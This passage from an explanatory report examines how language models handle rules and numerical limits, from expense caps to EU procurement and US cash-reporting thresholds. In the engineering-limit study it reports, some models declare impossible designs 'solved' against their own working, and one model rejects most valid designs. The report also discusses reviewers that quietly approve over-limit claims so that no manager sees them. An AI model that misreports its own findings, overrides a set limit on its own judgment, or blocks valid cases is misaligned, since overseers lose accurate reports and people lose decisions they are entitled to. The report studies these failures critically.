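A meal cap leaves similar gaps. The phrase "75 US dollars a day" does not define a day, and an employee who flies from Tokyo to Honolulu after dinner can land that morning and eat a second dinner on the same date. Two reviewers who can both compare a total with 75 could still disagree about whether the two dinners count together. A program would at least settle the question the same way each time, whereas a language model has to decide it again for each claim and may not always decide it the same way. The four researchers recommended written specifications and rigorous testing for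 this reason. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they also wanted open access to the code and a body to set standards for automated enforcement.

### When a rule's wording and purpose conflict

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 language models. They used Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule, which is meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guest with an unruly dog breaks both the wording and the purpose of the rule. A blind guest with a well-trained guide dog breaks only the wording, and a guest with a squawking parrot breaks only the purpose. The models had to judge whether each guest "broke the rule".

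The other three rules banned shoes in an apartment, shooting wild animals, and vehicles in a park. The vehicle rule comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller, as *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) recounts. None of the rules contains a number.

The first experiment compared 115 people with four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. A rule's wording and its purpose both affected the answers of people and of every model, and wording usually counted for more. With the published stories, the models' agreement that someone had broken the rule rose by 3.1 to 4.2 points on a seven-point scale when the wording was violated, and by 1.7 to 2.6 points when the purpose was. Nunes and colleagues also wrote new stories that the models could not have seen in training. Both people and models put a little less weight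 on the wording in these, which suggests the models were not just repeating memorised answers.

The second experiment used four newer and smaller models, with different instructions and a reversed answer scale. These changes shifted the answers somewhat, but wording and purpose still mattered in every version.

The next two experiments added a remark about time to the prompt. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they must wait 15 seconds. The remark didn't change how much computation the models had available, but it still affected some of their judgments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that cases like the guide dog broke the rule 70% of the time when the prompt called for 15 seconds of reflection, and only 54% of the time when it mentioned four seconds. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 98% and 89%. The remark made no difference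 for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. It affected all four of the newer small models, though less reliably than wording and purpose did.

These figures would be troubling in an expense reviewer, because one that judged this way could both miss violations and block claims that are within the cap. A sensible 78-dollar dinner is like the guide dog, since it breaks the wording of the cap but arguably not its purpose. If Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the two alike, it would approve 30% to 46% of such claims, depending on an irrelevant sentence in the prompt. An extravagant 74-dollar lunch is more like the parrot, and nearly half the time Gemini judged that cases like the parrot broke the rule.

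The final experiment tested five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high levels of extended reasoning. A rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's answers, and more reasoning made no detectable difference for most models. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal with more reasoning. Breaking the wording raised its share of answers finding a violation by about 79 percentage points at low effort and about 69 at high effort. An organisation therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model stick more closely to a limit.

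Nunes and colleagues treat attention to purpose as a sign that models have mastered the concept of a rule, and people judge this way too. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people may blame someone who violates the spirit of a law without breaking its letter. But enforcing a numerical cap is a different job from taking part in a psychology experiment. Nunes and colleagues gave the models the purpose of each rule along with its wording, and did not tell them to go by the wording alone. A model told to do that might do much better.

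This may also help explain why GPT-5 looked so literal in the accident case. The distraction there was sympathy, which the law plainly treats as irrelevant, whereas a reasonable reader might consider a rule's purpose. Expense policies often state their purpose too, for instance by asking employees to spend the company's money wisely. A tester could easily adapt the experiment by writing four claims, for a sensible and an extravagant meal at 74 dollars and the same two meals at 78, and checking whether anything except the amount changes the verdict.

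Tests on criminal cases collected by Tu and colleagues show that developers can change the kind of error a model makes. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, failed to match the court's decision in 58 of the 128 test cases. In 39 of these it tended to rely on unsupported grounds, and in 19 it tended to apply the statute too rigidly. When the researchers ran the same model inside a system that searches the legal materials as it reasons, the unsupported judgments fell from 39 to 2, but the rigid ones rose from 19 to 23. That change would be more suitable for enforcing a spending cap than for sentencing in court.

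The numbers in these cases are prison sentences. GPT-5.6 matched the recorded sentence exactly in 85% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 29%. But each model had to choose a suitable number, while an expense reviewer compares an amount with a limit the company has already set. The measure that places each judgment also puts a sentence of 11 months very close to one of 12, but an error that small can reverse the verdict when a rule sets a cap.

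### Whether an enforcer should be so literal

The literal behaviour of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro seems right for an expense reviewer applying a numerical cap, because the company has already decided how much is too much. Employees choose what to write in the explanation box, so a reviewer that responds to sympathetic stories favours the employees who write the best ones.

Legal realists would be less impressed. They argue that judges depart from the strict wording of the law for moral and practical reasons, and that this is often good. Posner and Saran explain that, on this view, decisions that look like errors may help the law develop and keep the public's trust, so a perfectly literal machine could endanger the rule of law. Their earlier study, *Judge AI*, gives this objection some support. It used a war crimes case in which professional judges had paid less attention to precedent than law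 students and had ruled for a sympathetic defendant more often, and GPT-4o decided like the students. Literal judgment may therefore be typical of beginners, if people become less literal as they gain experience.

The history of the Kansas cap also supports the realists. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected caps of this kind, so the judges who resisted this one were not unusual. But the Kansas court acted openly and removed the cap for everyone. A trial judge who finds a reason to apply Nebraska law helps one injured person and leaves the cap in place for the next. A reviewer that quietly approves a 78-dollar claim likewise helps one claimant without changing the cap, and the company does not learn that its cap may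 be too low.

Another objection is that lawmakers often set limits expecting officials to be lenient. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) warns against perfectly enforcing laws written on that assumption. If a legislature chose 60 miles per hour knowing that the police ignore anyone below 65, a program that issues tickets at 61 enforces a stricter law than the legislature intended. Likewise, a company whose managers have always approved 78-dollar dinners would tighten its policy, without changing its wording, by installing a reviewer that applies the limit literally. The programmers in the speed-limit experiment seem to have shared this concern. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all of them said no except one, who wanted a secret exception for herself.

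An organisation can answer much of this objection by writing the leniency into the rule. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and a company that doesn't mind $78 dinners can raise its cap to $80 for everyone.

However, nobody can write down every exception. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires its designers to predict circumstances. Translating even a known exception into code can go wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that advises the public. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when the team included an upper-level law student. The participants did not notice the errors. Their source text included vague terms as well as definite ones, so a simple spending cap should be easier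 to translate. But the cap's exceptions may be just as vague, such as a higher limit for "important clients".

Exceptions that nobody foresaw can go to a person. Hartzog and colleagues propose something similar for law enforcement, arguing that a government that automates one stage of the process should deliberately preserve human judgment at another. The travel policy already does this by sending the 78-dollar claim to a manager, who could approve it because the restaurant was the only one open. For expenses, this answers the realists fairly well, since the employee can still get a merciful decision from someone with the authority to make it. It works less well when a decision can't wait for a person, or when so many claims arrive that managers approve them without reading.

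Escalation also depends on the reviewer applying the rule literally. If it approves the 78-dollar claim because the dinner seems sensible, the manager never sees the claim and can't consider an exception.

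## How language models compare numbers and units

Even an enforcer that applies a cap strictly must determine whether a value exceeds it. Small models that answer immediately make many mistakes when two amounts are close and in different units. The best models of late 2026 can detect that a value breaks a limit when it is only 0.01% over. However, some strong models calculate a limit correctly, identify that the value exceeds it, and approve the case anyway. The experiments behind these findings isolate numerical comparison, but they use lengths, volumes, quiz questions and engineering problems rather than written company policies.

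### How a model receives a number

A language model receives the number 78 as text rather than as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model then looks up a list of learned values for each token. Neither step has a built-in rule that 78 is greater than 75, so the model has to learn the order of numbers from its training text.

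Developers split numbers in different ways. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models mostly receive one digit at a time, while the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI mainly receive groups of three digits. Many tokenizers merge the strings that occur most often. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) explains that such a tokenizer might keep 12345 whole but split 12346 into 123 and 46, which makes it hard for a model to learn a consistent rule about place value.

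The best-known failure is answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number skills, mentions it as a surprising error by models that could otherwise solve difficult school exams. Ni blames the tokenizer, which often splits the two numbers into "9 . 11" and "9 . 9", which can lead the model to compare 11 with 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 step by step and still gets the answer wrong. The model correctly finds that the whole parts are equal, but then picks 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8.

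Tokens are probably only part of the explanation. 9.11 is smaller than 9.9 as a decimal but comes after it in software versions and manual sections, so models have seen both orders in their training text. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied the failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under the hypothesis that it depends on the prompt's format, and compared the bare question with the same question preceded by the letter "Q". If adding the letter affects the answer, the tokens inside the two numbers can't be the whole cause, since they stay the same.

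Older small models also made mistakes with whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. The model picked the larger number 94% of the time when the ones digit differed, 97% when the tens digit did, and 92% when the hundreds digit did, so a bigger gap didn't reliably make the task easier. When the model added numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, which suggests that it handled each digit separately. Such an error could make the day's meals of 42 and 36 dollars total 68 dollars instead of 78, and the claim would pass.

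More recently, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) reported in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that language models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When the notations differed, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50% to 70% of questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that does not use extended reasoning, scored 94%, and its errors were most common when the two numbers were close.

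The small models' internal activity contained more information than their answers showed. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read that activity after the question, and it identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Ordinary training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and training that also improved the internal comparison raised it to 95%. Developers of small guard models for numerical rules could therefore probably fix much of this weakness by training the models on examples in the right notation.

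A model in current use is therefore unlikely to misjudge 78 dollars against a limit of 75. Policies can also avoid the old decimal error, in which a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9, by writing every number with the same number of decimal places. Prices usually have two, so a receipt shows 9.90 instead of 9.9. Doses are riskier, because a model that makes this error could also rank 0.25 milligrams above 0.5.

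### Comparing quantities in different units

Sasaki and colleagues tested how models handle numbers combined with units. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" in five settings. Three used units from a single system: metric lengths from millimetres to kilometres, imperial lengths from inches to miles, and metric masses from milligrams to tonnes. The other two mixed metric and imperial units, one using all eight length units and the other using grams, kilograms, ounces and pounds. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

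Five of the seven models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. These were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The other two were instruction-following versions of the smaller Qwen3 models. All seven had to name the larger quantity without first writing out any working.

To measure how close each pair was, Sasaki and colleagues defined the *Quantity Margin*. If the first quantity has the number *r*₁ and a unit of size *s*₁, and the second has *r*₂ and *s*₂, then

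QM = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂.

The logarithms are in base 10, and the unit sizes are relative to a base unit such as the metre. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger, and a negative one means the second is. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, a centimetre has size 0.01 and a metre has size 1, so

QM = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.041 − 0.079 − 2 − 0 ≈ −0.04.

The sign shows that 1.2 m is longer, and the small value shows that the two lengths are close. Because the margin is a logarithm, it measures ratios. A margin of 1 means one quantity is ten times the other, whatever the units.

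All seven models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. In one set of 5,000 comparisons, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was between 10 and 100 times the other. It fell to 87–88% for margins between 0.2 and 0.5, and to 75–79% for margins below 0.2. Letting the model answer with A or B instead of writing out the quantity raised accuracy for margins below 0.2 only to 79–82%. Pairs that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than pairs within one system.

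Wording also mattered somewhat. Qwen3-4B-Base tended to do better when the question asked for the larger quantity instead of the smaller, and when it spelled out "centimeter" instead of using "cm". Swapping the order of the two quantities changed the model's choice in about 6% of pairs. An enforcer with this weakness might reach a different verdict depending on whether the prompt gives the limit or the amount first.

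These tests provide little evidence about amounts just above or below a cap, which are the cases that matter most. Sasaki and colleagues counted a pair as near the boundary if its margin was at most 0.2, which includes quantities up to 58% apart (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). Around a cap of 75 dollars, that band runs from about 47 to 119 dollars. A 78-dollar claim has a margin of log(78/75), or 0.017, and a total 1% over the limit has a margin of about 0.004. Accuracy was still falling as the margin shrank, so a small model could easily do worse than 75% on pairs 1% apart, but the published scores don't divide the band any further.

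### Number cues and unit cues

Sasaki and colleagues found that the models' answers fit a crude method better than they fit converting one quantity to the other's unit, as a careful person would. The crude method combines two separate cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. When the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the much larger number favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m, so the cues almost cancel.

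This method works well when both cues agree, as they do for 5 km against 3 m. It fails near the boundary, where the two lengths are almost equal. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, but 130 cm is longer. In both comparisons the centimetre length has the larger number and the metre is the larger unit, so a model that used only the direction of each cue would give the same answer.

Sasaki and colleagues first tested this account with surrogates, which are simple statistical models that predict how strongly the language model will prefer one answer over the other. They gave each surrogate different information and measured how much of the variation in the preferences it could predict. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the scores were:

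| Information given to the surrogate | All pairs | Pairs near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The Quantity Margin alone | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Across all pairs, the margin predicts the model's preferences fairly well, because most pairs are easy and the model gets them right. Near the boundary, the margin predicts almost none of the variation in preferences, while the two crude cues still predict most of it.

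That contrast comes partly from the method, because these surrogates were linear and a straight line based on the margin can predict little within a narrow band. When the researchers used a small neural network instead, the margin's score near the boundary rose to 0.356 and the common scale's to 0.359. The number and unit differences still did much better, at 0.736. The simplest version of the account also fails for lengths that mixed metric and imperial units. In that setting, the directions of the two cues predicted nothing near the boundary, although a broad set of rough cues still scored 0.636.

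The second test changed the model's internal activity directly. The researchers found one part of this activity that seemed to represent the difference between the numbers and another that seemed to represent the difference between the units. They then replaced each part with the same part from another question. Suppose the model is comparing 2 cm with 5 m, and the researchers put in the number difference from "900 m or 3 m", which is log 300, or 2.48, and the unit difference from "4 cm or 7 m", which is −2. The total is 0.48, so if the account is right, the model should now choose 2 cm, even though it is shorter.

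The answer came out as predicted in 89.1% of such interventions, averaged over three of Qwen3-4B-Base's layers, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers instead replaced two parts that each represented a whole quantity on a common scale, the figure was 80.8% on the same pairs. The two cues therefore steer the answer more reliably, but 80.8% is still well above chance, so the model seems to represent converted quantities to some extent as well. Sasaki and colleagues accept that the same model may use both crude cues and exact computation.

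An organisation that relies on a small, fast enforcer can avoid much of this difficulty by writing each limit in the unit that incoming cases use. If a baggage policy sets its limit in centimetres and customers enter centimetres, the enforcer only has to compare the numbers. This is harder with currencies because exchange rates change from day to day.

### One quantity in several notations

Changing the notation of a quantity should never change the answer. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with 3,600 short arithmetic problems about things like boards, tanks and speeds. Each problem had a standard version and at least one rewrite, for 8,600 prompts in total. The rewrites replaced quantities with exact equivalents, turning decimals into fractions, whole numbers into scientific notation, percentages into decimals, digits into words, or metres into centimetres.

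The five systems were all models with downloadable weights: Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral Small 4. They answered 96.9% to 99.6% of the standard versions correctly, but got every version of a problem right only 84.8% to 98.1% of the time. They gave the same answer to every version, a property called *representation invariance*, 85.1% to 98.1% of the time. They almost never gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a tester who tried only one notation would miss most of the failures.

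Mistral Small 4 had by far the most trouble with units. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the problem stated lengths or volumes in a smaller unit than the one the answer required. Of its 301 remaining errors, 265 were wrong by an exact power of ten. One problem asked for the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that were each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly multiplied 11 by 330 but answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. It had apparently kept the number of centimetres and changed only the label.

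An error of this kind matters even when a case is far from the limit. If a policy allows up to 50 metres of timber, an enforcer that reads the boards as 3,630 metres will block an order that is well within the limit. If the policy instead requires at least 50 metres, the same error will lead the enforcer to approve an order that clearly violates the rule.

The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of problem. Mistral Small 4 was right 98% of the time when combining two volumes, but only 44% of the time when multiplying a length. Half of its answers to the converted problems had 11 tokens or fewer, barely enough for the final line. The Qwen models typically wrote 168 to 205 tokens on these problems and got at least 99.7% right. It is plausible that showing the working prevents the error, but Atta-Duncan didn't vary the length of the replies separately, so these results don't prove it.

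One possible safeguard is to give the model the same case in several notations and flag the case if the answers disagree. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 of the problems and got 122 flags across the five systems, but 121 of them were false alarms. Rewording the question without changing the notation produced only 15 flags. The models made hardly any errors on these problems, so the check might be more useful on harder ones.

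Some apparent failures came from the software that marked the answers. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit, and a *parser* (a program that extracts the answer from the reply) read that line. The parser accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4, a normal way to write the same number. With this parser, the five systems scored between 0.5% and 34.7% on problems in scientific notation. After Atta-Duncan converted such answers into a form the parser could read, the scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Many of the remaining failures were replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

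The same parser accepted "3630 meters" because the format was correct. A policy enforcer usually depends on a parser too, since other software has to read its verdict. Bifrost's defaults, described earlier, let content through when the parser can't read the judge's reply, so a parser that is too strict would cause missed violations even if the model judged every case correctly.

### Extended reasoning and arithmetic

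Sasaki and colleagues required immediate answers in their tests, but they also looked at some replies from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same small size that reasons before it answers. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, which are only 1% apart, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. In an easier case, the model also relied on noticing that one quantity was far larger. These are individual examples with no accuracy figure, but they show that a small model can convert units correctly when it can write out the steps.

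Ni tested how extended reasoning affects Gemini 3, a Google model, by running it at its minimal and high settings on comparison, conversion and arithmetic tests from *Number Cookbook*. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%. Calculations such as long additions improved most, probably because the model could write down intermediate results and carry digits correctly. The average request used 6,247 tokens at the high setting and 293 at the minimal one, a roughly 21-fold increase.

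On numbers of normal length, however, the high setting lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. Amounts in company policies are rarely long, so this result is more relevant to an enforcer than the improvement on long numbers. Ni attributes the drop to overthinking, meaning that extra steps give a model more chances to make mistakes on a task it already does well.

Some of Ni's other scores are strange enough to raise doubts about the grading. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school word problems with the numbers changed. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of the main set, but Gemini 3 at its minimal setting solved 26.4%, even though it answered 77.2% of the questions on arithmetic in context in another benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the main set and 85.5% on a version that should be harder because each problem has an extra clause. Ni concludes that skill with isolated numbers doesn't always carry over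 to numbers in prose.

Answer format could explain these results at least as well. A model shouldn't get ten points better at harder problems, but its score might rise if the longer problems happened to produce replies that were easier to mark. Gemini's minimal setting has no hidden reasoning, so any working has to appear in the reply. In the *Number Cookbook* tests, its visible replies averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting. A parser that expects a bare number could easily pick the wrong one from a longer reply. Atta-Duncan's results show that a mismatch between reply format and parser can make the parser miss almost every correct answer.

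Ni's paper describes no procedure for extracting answers, so only the raw replies could show whether the marking affected the scores. Without them, the 26.4% is poor evidence that the model couldn't do the sums. The gain from 63.4% to 85.0% is somewhat more believable, because if the marking simply favoured short replies, the high setting should also have scored higher on numbers of normal length, and it scored lower.

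### From a correct comparison to a correct decision

A model can correctly identify the larger of two numbers and still fail to act on the comparison. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt showed a possible answer to a quiz question, gave the probability that it was correct, and told the model to abstain if the probability was below a threshold. If the probability was 70%, for example, the model should have given the answer when the threshold was 50% and abstained when it was 90%. Both numbers were in the prompt, so the model only had to compare them.

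On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. The scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually, but even a fairly gradual response with its thresholds in the right places would score about 0.22. In a related test, the models had to estimate their own chance of being right. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. By contrast, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that instruction in place changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

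Moon's experiment is one of the few that test a numerical threshold itself, and models of the size it used are common as guard models because they are cheap to run. Moon's models lacked the special training that guard models receive for their task. Still, a company that raises its meal cap from 75 to 80 dollars should check that its guard model's decisions change for claims of 78 dollars.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, ran the most demanding test of recent frontier models near a limit. The problems involved steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. Half of the problems stated a load or speed beyond the limit, which made the design impossible, and the rest stated one within it. The load or speed differed from the limit by 0.01% to 30%. Each model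 had to calculate several engineering quantities and report either "solved" or "cannot solve", without being warned that some designs were impossible.

The task is much harder than checking a meal cap, because the model has to work out the limit as well as compare a value with it. The main set contained 20 impossible beams and 18 impossible disks. Nine of the 12 models rejected the following numbers of them:

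| Model | Beams rejected (of 20) | Disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |

None of these nine models rejected a possible design in the main set. Some of the misses were calls that returned no answer, including 15 of Gemini 4 Argon's beams. On further problems closer to the limit, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, again without rejecting a possible one. The smallest violation was 0.01%, which would be less than one cent on a 75-dollar cap.

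Claude Fable 5.1 behaved as if it allowed a small tolerance. In a separate set of beams, it accepted all six that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over. On a 75-dollar cap, those violations would be about 2 cents and 8 cents. Yang and Wang don't treat this as a general tolerance, because the model missed some larger violations elsewhere. An engineer might reasonably accept a value 0.03% over, since measurements are often rounded. An amount on a receipt is exact, so the same tolerance would be a mistake in an expense reviewer, though it would cost little.

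The more worrying failures came from Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which accepted beams loaded 10% or even 30% beyond the point of collapse. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because the models' typical error was at most 0.014% when Yang and Wang asked them only for the limit. These models accepted an impossible design in 74 replies. In 27 of those, all from the two Opus models, the model reported "solved" despite writing that the load or speed was over the limit, or giving a limit lower than the load or speed. In another 29, the answer matched a changed version of the problem, such as one with a stronger beam, in which the design would have been possible.

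Yang and Wang considered several innocent explanations for the acceptance of impossible beams. The problems didn't specify which of two beam sections determined the strength at the middle support, and under a generous reading most of the impossible beams were possible. But when the researchers stated the rule and specified that all the numbers were exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of 20 impossible beams, even though it wrote in 13 of those replies that the load was too high. Another possibility was that the model accepted the beams to avoid discarding its other answers, since three of the four quantities for each beam remained valid after collapse and one status covered all four. If so, asking for fewer valid answers should have made rejection more common, but it made rejection less common for Opus 5.

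Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full answer, but rejected all 40 when the researchers asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of the beams it received in this form, and neither model rejected a possible design. Both models could therefore judge the limit correctly, and the failure appeared when that judgment was part of a larger task.

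An expense reviewer that only has to decide whether a day's meals exceed 75 dollars is in an easier position than an agent that has to read the receipts, fill in the form, write to the employee and issue the payment.

Giving Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 a Python tool didn't solve this problem, as neither model rejected detectably more impossible designs. In 22 of the 28 cases that Opus 5 accepted, its code had printed a limit below the stated value. Code helps when a model calculates badly, but these models already calculated well. A reference sheet that gave the limit and stated in words whether the value was above or below it did help. With the sheet, the three models tested rejected 159 of 160 impossible designs in full answers, although one of them, GPT-6-Luna, also rejected many possible disks.

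Telling models to be more cautious had mixed results. Yang and Wang tried a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer and took away nine for a wrong one. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of the 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, without any false alarms. But under the same rule, Haiku 5.5 also rejected 16 of the 20 beams within the limit. In an expense system, that error rate would send most valid claims to a manager.

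The better remedy may be to ask the model about the limit separately, before asking for anything else. Yang and Wang suggest this for engineering software but recommend first testing how many more violations it catches and how many valid cases it blocks. They tested the separate question on only three models, and the third, GPT-6-Luna, still missed 6 of 20 impossible disks.

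## Limits stated in one currency and amounts in another

The exchange rate between dollars and yen changes daily, so a policy that caps meals at 75 dollars doesn't set a limit in yen unless it gives a rate, or says whose rate to use and for which date. Otherwise, two reviewers could convert the same receipt correctly and disagree about whether the meal was within the limit. The company in the earlier example avoided this problem by setting a rate of 150 yen to the dollar in its policy.

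### When the exchange rate decides the case

The two Tokyo receipts come to 11,700 yen. At 155 yen to the dollar, that is 75.48 dollars, which is over the cap. At 157 it is 74.52 dollars, which is within it. The verdict changes at

11,700 / 75 = 156 yen to the dollar.

An amount that is x% over or under the limit crosses it when the exchange rate moves about x% in the right direction. At 150 yen to the dollar, the claim is worth 78 dollars, which is 4% over the cap, and a 4% rise in the rate brings it down to exactly 75. A 300-dollar claim would stay over the cap unless the yen lost three-quarters of its value. Ordinary currency movements therefore matter mainly for amounts close to the limit.

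If a policy doesn't specify an exchange rate, several could apply. An employee may eat on Monday, see the charge posted on Wednesday and file the claim on Friday, and each day has its own rate. The card company's rate may also include a fee that the market rate doesn't. If the policy uses the rate on the filing date, an employee whose claim is near the cap can delay filing until the rate is more favorable.

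Rounding the exchange rate can also change the decision. At 155 yen to the dollar, one yen is worth 0.00645 dollars. An enforcer that rounds this to 0.006 values the claim at 70.20 dollars and approves it.

### How the law fixes a rate

Public authorities in the EU must follow EU-wide rules when they award contracts above certain values in euros, and the EU converts these limits into other currencies in advance. The European Commission's *Corresponding values of the thresholds* (2025) lists the 2026 and 2027 equivalents for member states that do not use the euro. The limit of 140,000 euros becomes 603,400 Polish zloty or 1,044,400 Danish kroner. All the zloty figures in the list use a rate of 4.31 to the euro, and all the krone figures use 7.46.

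Suppose the market rate later falls to 4.25 zloty per euro, and a Polish ministry plans to spend 600,000 zloty on equipment. That is about 141,200 euros at the market rate, but the purchase is still below the legal limit of 603,400 zloty. An enforcer would get this case wrong if it converted the amount at the day's rate, but it can compare the two zloty amounts without converting anything.

The law also specifies two details that an enforcer could easily miss. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Public Contracts* explains that the rules cover contracts "equal to or greater than" the limit, before value added tax. A contract for exactly 603,400 zloty is therefore covered, but one priced at 700,000 zloty including Poland's 23% tax is not, because its price before tax is about 569,100 zloty.

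The limit that applies depends on when the authority publishes the tender. According to Mondaq's *New public procurement thresholds*, the Danish limit for central government fell by about 20,000 kroner at the start of 2026, but tenders published by 31 December 2025 keep the old limit even if the authority signs the contract in 2026. A contract for 1,050,000 kroner would be below the limit if the authority advertised it in December and above it if the authority advertised it in January.

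Even the limit in euros depends on exchange rates. Arthur Cox's *Public procurement thresholds for 2026-2027* shows that it fell from 143,000 to 140,000 euros because a World Trade Organization agreement requires the EU to adjust it for currency movements. A model that learned the old figure in training could misjudge a contract priced in euros. The Commission's list also covers only six currencies, so an authority that receives a quote in US dollars has to find a rate elsewhere.

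For goods in transit, traders do the conversion themselves at a rate the authorities publish. The UK government's guidance, *December 2025 — euro exchange rates*, requires traders to convert their guarantees, including a standard voucher for 10,000 euros, at the European Commission's official rates for 2026.

Under US law, institutions convert each amount instead of the limit. Banks and some other businesses must report cash transactions that total more than 10,000 dollars in a day, and foreign banknotes count toward the total. The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, gives the filing instructions in *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)* (2017). The instructions require the exchange rate for the business day of the transaction but let each institution choose its source. If a customer brings in 8,600 euros, a bank whose source gives 1.160 dollars to the euro values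 the cash at 9,976 dollars and need not report it. Another bank, using 1.165 on the same day, values it at 10,019 dollars and must file a report.

The definition of a business day depends on the type of business. A bank uses the day on which it normally posts transactions, a casino uses its gaming day, and a currency exchanger uses the calendar day. A cash transaction just after midnight can therefore fall on different dates, with different exchange rates, depending on the business.

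FinCEN also tells institutions to round dollar amounts up, so 15,265.25 becomes 15,266. Rounding up a total can't change the result when the test is "more than" a whole number of dollars. With a limit of 10,000 dollars, a total of 10,000.40 becomes 10,001 and is over the limit either way, while 9,999.50 becomes 10,000 and is not over it either way. Rounding to the nearest dollar would turn 10,000.40 into 10,000, which is no longer over the limit. It would do the same to the Tokyo claim at 155 yen to the dollar, turning 75.48 into 75. Rounding each amount up before adding can also change the result. Three deposits worth 3,333.10 dollars each total 9,999.30, but an enforcer that rounds each one up first gets 10,002.

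Exchanging currency counts towards both the cash a bank receives and the cash it pays out. In one of FinCEN's examples, a customer deposits 6,000 dollars, withdraws 4,000 and exchanges 5,000 for euros. The bank has received 11,000 dollars and paid out 9,000, and it must report only the amount it received.

The form includes both the dollar total and the foreign amount in its original currency, and people have confused the two. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2005) about an earlier version of the form, FinCEN added "Do not convert to U.S. dollars" to the instructions for the foreign amount and excused institutions from correcting old reports in which they had converted it. An enforcer that fills in such a form has to know when not to convert an amount.

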